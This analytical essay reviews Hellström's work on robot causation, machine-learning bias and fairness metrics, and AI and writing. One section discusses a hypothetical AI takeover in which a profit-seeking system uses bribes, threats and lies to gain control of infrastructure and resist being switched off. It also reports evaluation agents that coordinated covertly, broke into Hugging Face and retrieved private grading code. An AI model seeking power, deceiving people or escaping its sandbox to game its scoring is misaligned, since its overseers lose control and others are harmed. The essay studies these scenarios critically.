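To explain why something happened, a robot must distinguish causation from correlation. Hellström (2021), in *The relevance of causation in robotics*, illustrates the difference with an ice-cream shop owner who notices that sales are higher on days when electricity consumption is high. Hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and the use of electricity for air conditioning, so switching on all the lamps would not sell more ice cream.

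Some invented numbers make the point precise. Suppose half of all days are hot. The shop sells well on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool days, and electricity consumption is high on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool days. When the owner merely observes high consumption, there is a 90% chance that the day is hot. The probability of good sales (E) given high consumption (C) is then

P(E|C) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

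Now suppose that she switches everything on, whatever the weather. This is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(C). Her decision does not change the weather, so half of these days are still hot, and

P(E|do(C)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

Hellström adopts the definition that C causes E if P(E|do(C)) is greater than P(E). Here both are 0.50, so the lamps don't affect sales, although high consumption is a good *sign* of a busy day.

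A randomised trial assigns an intervention by chance and estimates only its average effect. Hellström imagines a medicine that makes all men healthier and all women sicker. A trial with equal numbers of each could show an average effect of zero, even though the medicine affected everyone. Explaining a single case usually requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can observe this directly, because each patient either took the medicine or did not. A robot that has to explain why a particular resident fell faces the same difficulty, and Hellström thinks reasoning about individual cases probably matters more for robots than averages do.

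### Eight causal skills for robots

Hellström adapts his list of causal skills from a model of human evolution by Marlize Lombard and Peter Gärdenfors. Their model has seven grades, which he rearranges into eight categories that need not develop in any fixed order.

| Purpose | Skill | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 1. Sensory–motor learning | The robot tries random joint settings and learns how its arm moves |
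| Learning | 2. Learning how it affects the world | It learns that pressing a button starts a computer |
| Learning | 3. Learning about the causal world | It learns that ice on the road can make people slip |
| Inferring human causes | 4. Dyadic causal understanding | It sees a leg kick and infers the muscle forces behind the movement |
| Inferring human causes | 5. Mind reading | It sees someone take juice from the fridge and infers thirst |
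| Inferring human causes | 6. Detached mind reading | It finds an empty bottle and infers that someone drank the juice |
| Deciding | 7. Planning | It pushes a door because pushing will open it |
| Deciding | 8. Causal innovation | After driving into a closed door, it works out what would have happened if it had knocked |

Robots can learn causes by experimenting. In one study that Hellström reviews, a Baxter robot watched a person push a block with a hoe and built a provisional graph of which variables affected which. It could not determine the direction of some of the effects from observation alone, so it changed one variable itself and measured the result. In other work, an iCub humanoid learned by experiment that an object's colour makes no difference to how much water it displaces.

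Inferring the causes of people's behaviour is less certain, because the robot usually cannot experiment on them. Someone who takes juice from the fridge may be thirsty, but may also be cleaning the fridge or fetching a drink for a guest. A care robot that assumes thirst may recommend a blood sugar test to someone who isn't thirsty. The 2018 model has the same weakness, because its robot has to infer a belief from behaviour that several beliefs could cause.

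Hellström says he does not define the category of causal innovation very precisely. He uses it for abilities such as common sense, imagination and curiosity, many of which involve counterfactual questions.

His best example of a robot confusing cause and effect is a self-driving car that learns to brake by imitating a human driver. It learns from pictures taken by a camera inside the car, which show the brake indicator lamp. The lamp is lit whenever the driver brakes, so it predicts braking better than the presence of a pedestrian does, and the algorithm may learn to brake when the lamp is lit. This rule works very well on the recordings, but on the road the lamp stays dark until the car brakes, so the car would not stop for a pedestrian stepping out. More recordings of the same kind would not help. The researchers who described the problem proposed letting the car test its rule and learn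 from the results, or asking human experts for guidance.

### Has robotics caught up?

Hellström found earlier work in all eight categories, but very little in any except mind reading, and robotics papers rarely mentioned causation by name. Robots still relied on it. Planning assumes that actions have effects, and a robot that learns by trial and error is intervening in the world. Hellström describes learning from human demonstrations as causal by definition, because the demonstrator acts to bring something about. The brake lamp example shows why the vocabulary still matters, since an algorithm that looks only for correlations can miss the driver's reason for braking.

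Two papers from 2026 suggest that the field has progressed, though unevenly. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios*, Baldo, Castri and colleagues (2026) tested a communicative action. They simulated 100 trips along a busy corridor by a robot that sometimes flashed a light to ask people to make way. The robot reached its goal on 63% of the trips with the signal and 84% of those without, so the signal seemed to do harm. But the robot signalled only when the passage was narrow, often because of suitcases, which the signal could not clear. After adjusting for the suitcases, Baldo and colleagues found that the signal helped.

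Their study shows how a designer could draw the wrong conclusion from accurate records and remove a useful signal. The simulated pedestrians always obeyed the light, so the study cannot show that real people would. Baldo and colleagues write that most causal work in robotics so far has been about manipulating objects.

In *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026) had a robot learn in simulation how time and place affect crowding, how crowds and obstacles affect its speed, and how speed affects its battery. For real crowds, they kept this causal structure and updated only the probabilities, using a small amount of real data. At a poster session and a social event, the robot navigated more successfully than a non-causal alternative. Castri and colleagues say robotics has increasingly adopted causal methods, which is closer to the "causal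 revolution" Hellström hoped for than what he found in 2021.

His remarks on language models date from when GPT-3 was the leading model. He compared it to a giant lookup table and cited Pearl's view that deep learning amounts to advanced "curve fitting" and cannot answer causal questions. Pearl's argument concerns systems that learn only from passive observation. Language models also learn from text in which people report experiments and explain causes, and a robot can intervene for itself. Baldo and colleagues point out that robots produce data about interventions during ordinary operation, while in other fields such data are often expensive or unavailable. The invented details in the Málaga robot's explanations came from a model small enough to run locally, so they are weak evidence of what larger models can do.

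### What a responsible robot would need to know

A robot needs causal reasoning to explain its actions because, as Hellström notes, most and perhaps all explanations of actions are causal. It also needs causal reasoning to decide whether to speak. For example, a robot helping a pedestrian across a street should mention an approaching car if there is a risk of collision and the pedestrian has probably not seen it. To judge this, the robot must predict what will happen if it speaks and if it stays silent. Kim and Hinds found that explaining its actions does not necessarily spare a robot blame.

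Hellström again divides moral responsibility into causal responsibility and intention. Criminal law often tests causal responsibility by asking the counterfactual question of whether the victim would have been harmed "but for" the defendant's action. The test can fail when several agents act together. If ten soldiers shoot a prisoner, each can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died anyway. Intention requires a robot to at least be aware of how its actions and failures to act may bring about an event. Hellström concludes that robots we consider morally responsible will probably need skills from all eight categories, including counterfactual reasoning.

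This requirement is much stricter than the 2012 article's, under which a complex enough decision process could count as intention without any grasp of consequences. It makes more sense as a condition for *deserving* blame, which the earlier theory lacked. An agent that cannot foresee what its actions will cause, or work out what else it could have done, is a poor candidate for blame however independently it acts. The requirement does not predict whom people will blame, because people blamed even the remote-controlled Robovie, which had none of these skills.

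Responsibility may not require all eight skills. A paralysed general who orders a massacre is fully responsible for it, so sensory–motor learning seems unnecessary. Foreseeing harm, understanding how it affects others and comparing it with the alternatives seem essential. Even all eight skills would not be enough, because a robot could predict every death its plan would cause and still have no reason to care.

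## Bias in machine learning and the dangers of AI below human level

A self-driving car that learns to brake whenever its brake lamp is lit has picked up a misleading pattern from its training data. Programs that assess loan applicants or job seekers can pick up misleading or unjust patterns in the same way, and newspapers usually call the result "bias". In machine learning, the word originally meant a preference that every learning algorithm needs. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, distinguish these meanings and examine how one kind of bias affects another.

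### From a biased world to a biased model

Their taxonomy follows the steps of building a model, the finished function that turns a description of a case into an answer.

| Stage | Kind of bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Historical bias | In one data set, "cooking" occurs with "woman" far more often than with "man" |
| Data generation | Specification bias | A bank leaves race out of its data but keeps the area code, which can stand in for race |
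| Data generation | Measurement bias | A badly calibrated instrument gives readings that are all too high |
| Data generation | Sampling bias | A passport system that probably learned from too few pictures of Asian men decides that an Asian man's eyes are closed |
| Data generation | Annotator bias | People who label loan applications "approve" or "do not approve" pass on their prejudices |
| Data generation | Inherited bias | A program learns from the output of a smile detector that is biased with respect to age |
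| Learning | Inductive bias | The designer allows only straight-line relationships |
| Learning | Hyperparameter bias | The designer's choice of when to stop training affects which model comes out |
| Learning | Uncertainty bias | A program rejects applicants it is unsure about, and it is less sure about groups with little data |
| Finished model | Model bias | A program recognises snowmobiles outdoors but misses them indoors |

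The snowmobile example shows how bias can pass from training data to a model. Nearly all the training pictures of snowmobiles also contained snow (sampling bias), so the algorithm learned to detect snow. But Hellström and colleagues stress that bias in an earlier step may or may not reach the model, and that it sometimes improves the model. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes a way to check such claims by injecting one kind of bias at a time into the training data and measuring how fair the resulting model is.

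The taxonomy ends with the finished model, so it leaves out some harm that arises when the model is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a rival scheme by Harini Suresh and John Guttag, which includes deployment bias. Its example is a fingerprint system that engineers designed under controlled conditions and that Indian ration shops then used on labourers with worn fingerprints. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, adds feedback loops. If a program sends more police to a district, they make more arrests there, and the arrest data are then used to justify sending even more police. Hellström and colleagues mention this loop only as an example of sampling bias.

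Machines now also introduce specification bias. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026) tested nine language models that write machine-learning code and found that they included sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, in 88.3% of cases. The study counts every inclusion as bias, which is too simple, because leaving an attribute out often does little to reduce bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that when Amazon removed gendered terms from its hiring tool, the model relied on other proxies.

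### Why learning needs bias

Suppose an algorithm is given two examples, in which an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4, and must predict the output for 3. The line y = 2x fits both examples and gives 6. But y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2) also fits both, whatever the value of c, and gives 6 + 2c, which can be any number. The examples don't determine the prediction, so the algorithm must prefer some functions to others. Tom Mitchell called this preference "bias" in 1980, and researchers now call it inductive bias.

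The designer chooses a set of permitted functions, Ω, and the algorithm searches it for the function f with the smallest total error on the examples, usually the sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². If Ω is too large, the algorithm may fit noise in the examples and do badly on new cases, but if Ω is too small, no permitted function fits even the examples.

Waters and Honenberger (2025) point out in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* that this argument shows that learning needs some inductive bias, but not that more is better or that any particular choice is good, since one of the functions that fit the examples will get every new case wrong. A bad choice can also harm people. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes a hospital model that only adds up risk factors, so it underestimates the danger to patients whose chronic illnesses make each other worse, even when the data contain the pattern.

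### Equal treatment in numbers

Hellström and colleagues list several conditions that an unbiased model might have to meet. Let Ŷ be the model's decision on a loan (1 for approval) and y the right answer (1 if the applicant would repay). For two groups, A and B, four of the conditions are:

- Equal overall error: P(Ŷ ≠ y | A) = P(Ŷ ≠ y | B)
- Equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | y = 0, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | y = 0, B)
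- Equal false negative rates: P(Ŷ = 0 | y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | y = 1, B)
- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B)

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 in A and 20 in B would repay. The bank approves 35 applicants in each group, taking the creditworthy ones first.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 35 | 35 |
| Approved, but would default | 0 | 15 |
| Refused, but would repay | 15 | 0 |
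| Overall error | 15% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 0 of 50 = 0% | 15 of 80 = 18.75% |
| False negative rate | 15 of 50 = 30% | 0 of 20 = 0% |

The bank achieves demographic parity and equal overall error, yet it makes opposite mistakes in the two groups. It turns away nearly a third of the people in group A who would have repaid, and it lends to 15 people in group B who cannot repay.

A cleverer bank could not avoid the conflict. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove this in a few lines. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the share of those people whom the bank approves, and f the share of future defaulters whom it approves. The group's approval rate is then pt + (1 − p)f. If t and f are the same in both groups and the approval rates are equal too, subtracting one group's equation from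 the other's gives

(p_A − p_B)(t − f) = 0.

Here p_A − p_B is 0.3, so t must equal f, meaning a reliable applicant has no better chance of approval than a future defaulter. A lottery would meet this condition, but if it approved 40% of applicants, 52 of its 80 loans would go to people who default, compared with 15 of 70 under the first rule.

Parity can hurt the group it is supposed to help. Baumann illustrates this by valuing a repaid loan at +10 for the borrower, a default at −5, a mistaken refusal at −1 and a correct refusal at 0. Approving exactly those who would repay is then worth 500 to group A and 200 to group B. The 35-and-35 rule lowers this to 335 and 125, so both groups are worse off. Other values could change the result, but a designer who looks only at approval rates would not notice the harm.

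The best-known real case is COMPAS, a program American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. Bargh and colleagues explain that its makers designed it to satisfy predictive parity, which means that a given rating should be equally reliable for every group. But Baumann reports that ProPublica found it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Hellström and colleagues conclude that calling a model "fair" means little unless one specifies the kind of fairness.

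### The world as it is and as it should be

The error conditions all compare the model's predictions with y, the supposedly right answer. A bank rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it may use its loan officers' past decisions as y. If the officers were prejudiced, a model that copies them perfectly will have no errors in either group, so it will pass every error test despite being as prejudiced as they were.

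Hellström and colleagues distinguish "the world as it is" from "the world as it should be". Predicting what a bank will decide requires a model of the world as it is, including its prejudices, but a program that advises the bank should probably aim for the world as it should be. Google reportedly made such a choice for its image search. In 2018 women led only 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and a search for "CEO" showed mostly men until Google changed its algorithm to show more women.

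Demographic parity does not use y, because it defines the ideal world as one in which groups get equal results. This may suit a software company that wants more women programmers, but it would be absurd to apply it to arrests for violent crime, since men commit far more of it.

Later authors have kept the distinction. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025) adopts the terms of Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who call fairness measures "bias-preserving" if they take real-world labels as given and "bias-transforming" if they are meant to make the world fairer. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) define the desired world causally, as one where a protected attribute such as race has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. In that world the groups have equal repayment rates, so the fairness measures no longer conflict.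 They adjusted simulated data and American mortgage records to approximate such a world, and their models satisfied several fairness measures at once without losing accuracy on the adjusted data.

This solves the mathematical problem more than it solves the bank's problem. Suppose discrimination explains the whole gap between 50 and 20, and that in a just world 50 people in each group would repay. A bank using a perfect model of that world would approve 50 people in each group. But the borrowers have to repay in the actual world, where 30 of the 50 in group B would default unless someone also removed the disadvantages that keep them from repaying.

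### Using good bias against bad

Once designers have chosen a condition, they can build it into the learning step by removing from Ω every function that violates it. The algorithm then picks the best remaining function. A smaller set of functions means more inductive bias, so Hellström and colleagues describe this as increasing good bias to reduce bad bias. The restricted search is much harder, and programmers have to use approximations. Annotators can also introduce good bias, for instance by approving applicants from a disadvantaged group "too often".

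How fair the method makes an algorithm depends on the condition it imposes. Hellström and colleagues' example is equal overall error, which the 35-and-35 rule satisfies. An algorithm with that restriction could still refuse 15 reliable people in one group and lend to 15 future defaulters in the other.

### The missing causes

Hellström and colleagues' most serious complaint is that most measures of model bias ignore the causes behind the data, although the law treats discrimination as a causal process. Two towns could both have the loan figures above, one because employers refuse to hire people from group B and the other because group B consists mostly of students who do not yet earn much. Every statistical measure would give the same result in both towns, even though employers discriminate only in the first.

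Some researchers had already developed causal measures by 2020, as Hellström and colleagues acknowledge, but these depend on assumptions that are hard to check. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three methods of causal discovery to the same income data. Some pathways that mattered for fairness appeared under one method and were missing or unresolved under another. The researchers propose that institutions give causal claims about fairness only as much authority as the evidence supports, and accept "undetermined" as a legitimate result.

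Ferrara's more modest test, in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), checks whether group membership still affects a person's ranking after accounting for features relevant to the task. It doesn't require access to the model's inner workings, but someone has to decide which features are relevant. If the bank counts income as relevant, the test will detect no unfairness in the town where employers discriminate. The 2020 complaint was right, but causal methods still require judgement about which causes are unjust.

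### The power singularity

A biased program can do harm while it works as its owner intended. Hellström and Bensch (2022), in *Apocalypse now*, imagine one that pursues its owner's goal far too well. Their short essay appeared in "Curmudgeon Corner", a column for opinionated pieces in the journal *AI & Society*. People usually link the fear of an AI takeover to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the essay defines as a computer that can do everything that normally requires human intelligence. Hellström and Bensch argue that a much less capable system could be enough if it meets three requirements:

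1. It already affects the world in some way.
2. It has a basic ability to discover causal relationships and use them to reach its goal.
3. It has access to a relevant model of the world in which it can look for them.

Many systems met the first requirement in 2022, including self-driving cars and the algorithms that influence what people buy and whom they date. The second was harder to meet because a program that only analyses fixed data cannot intervene to find out what causes what. Hellström and Bensch thought the metaverse might provide the third. People meet as avatars in these simulated worlds, and an AI could control its own avatars to test, for example, which arguments persuade which kinds of people.

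In their example, a company tells an AI system to maximise profits. It begins with purchase recommendations and then creates virtual influencers to market products. It identifies people who favour tax cuts, looser competition law and fewer restrictions on AI, and gives them scholarships and campaign grants. Their lobbying helps it gain control of salary payments, credit cards and electricity. People could still "pull the plug", but they hesitate because they cannot predict what would stop working, and many of them benefit from the arrangement. The system has no ethical rules, and it learns from watching avatars that bribes, threats and lies sometimes work.

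Hellström and Bensch call the end point a power singularity, where humans can neither control nor understand how the AI gains further power. Power here means influence over society, whereas autonomous power in Hellström's earlier work meant what a machine can do on its own. They say the AI's power grows exponentially because existing power makes it possible to gain more, but growth is exponential only if each gain stays in proportion to the power already held. If a system starts with 100 units and resistance from courts and competitors halves each new gain, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and so on, it never gets beyond 120.

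### How much ability would it need?

Hellström and Bensch write that the system needs no "understanding" of the causal rules it finds. This is plausible for sales, where a shop's program can show two versions of an advertisement at random and keep the better one without knowing why it works. The system would get far fewer trials in politics. A competition law changes perhaps once in a decade, and no meeting of avatars can show how a real parliament would respond to a campaign grant. To plan such a step, the system would have to know a good deal about laws, companies and people, and combine that knowledge in new situations. That is already quite general intelligence, even if the system could not do *everything* a human can.

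The scenario requires a less capable system if people give it most of its control. Managers might hand over payroll, then credit, then electricity, because the system had done well each time. It would not need a grand plan, and the danger would lie mainly in how companies delegate. This version of the argument is more convincing.

The metaverse matters much less now that AI agents can act directly online, because they can experiment on real websites and observe the results. A simulated world would still be cheaper and easier to measure, but the argument doesn't depend on one.

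An incident in July 2026 comes close to part of the scenario. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieve private grading code.

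These agents had a narrow aim and used one success to reach the next, much as Hellström and Bensch feared, and they did not need a metaverse. But agents that can break into unfamiliar systems and coordinate in the hundreds have broad abilities, which supports the doubt that the scenario requires so little. METR could also reconstruct much of what happened, so the episode was far from a power singularity.

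The essay says that the road to AGI is "probably long" but notes that experts strongly disagree, and they still do. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI company DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Outside panels are more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. If Hassabis and Legg are right, the essay's "long before any AGI" will mean only a few years, but the danger it describes does not depend on when AGI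 arrives.

### The written word

In 2023 Hellström turned to a less dramatic worry, the effect of AI on writing, in an opinion article for the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, summarised in *The rise of AI will diminish our confidence in the written word*. He developed it into a longer essay, *AI and its consequences for the written word* (Hellström, 2024), which describes a worse and a milder future. In the worse one, an angry citizen has ChatGPT turn a list of points into a 50-page appeal against a refused building permit. The building committee has ChatGPT turn the appeal back into a list, which may or may not match the original. Nobody has read the full appeal, perhaps not even the citizen. People gradually lose the ability to write, and their thinking suffers because "what is not said at all is not thought at all". In the milder future, people use AI as ancient writers used their muses, for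 guidance on form and content, and write better as a result.

Cunha (2025), in *A Perishable Ability?*, uses a historical parallel to argue that the worse future is possible. Mycenaean Greeks stopped using their script, Linear B, when their palaces collapsed around 1200 BCE, and writing disappeared from the Aegean for centuries. But only a small group of palace scribes had used it, mostly for administration, and they stopped because they lost their employers, not because they handed the work to a machine. Cunha shows that a society can lose writing but does not measure whether anyone is losing it now.

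Language models that put race or gender into loan and hiring programs are a more direct hint of what Hellström feared. A programmer who lets a model write the code may never consider which attributes belong in it. This is a small case, and it shows an unexamined decision rather than a declining skill. In support of the milder future, Hellström cites research in which spelling and grammar checkers motivated writers and improved their texts. Those tools correct sentences that someone has already thought of, so the research reveals little about tools that supply the sentences.
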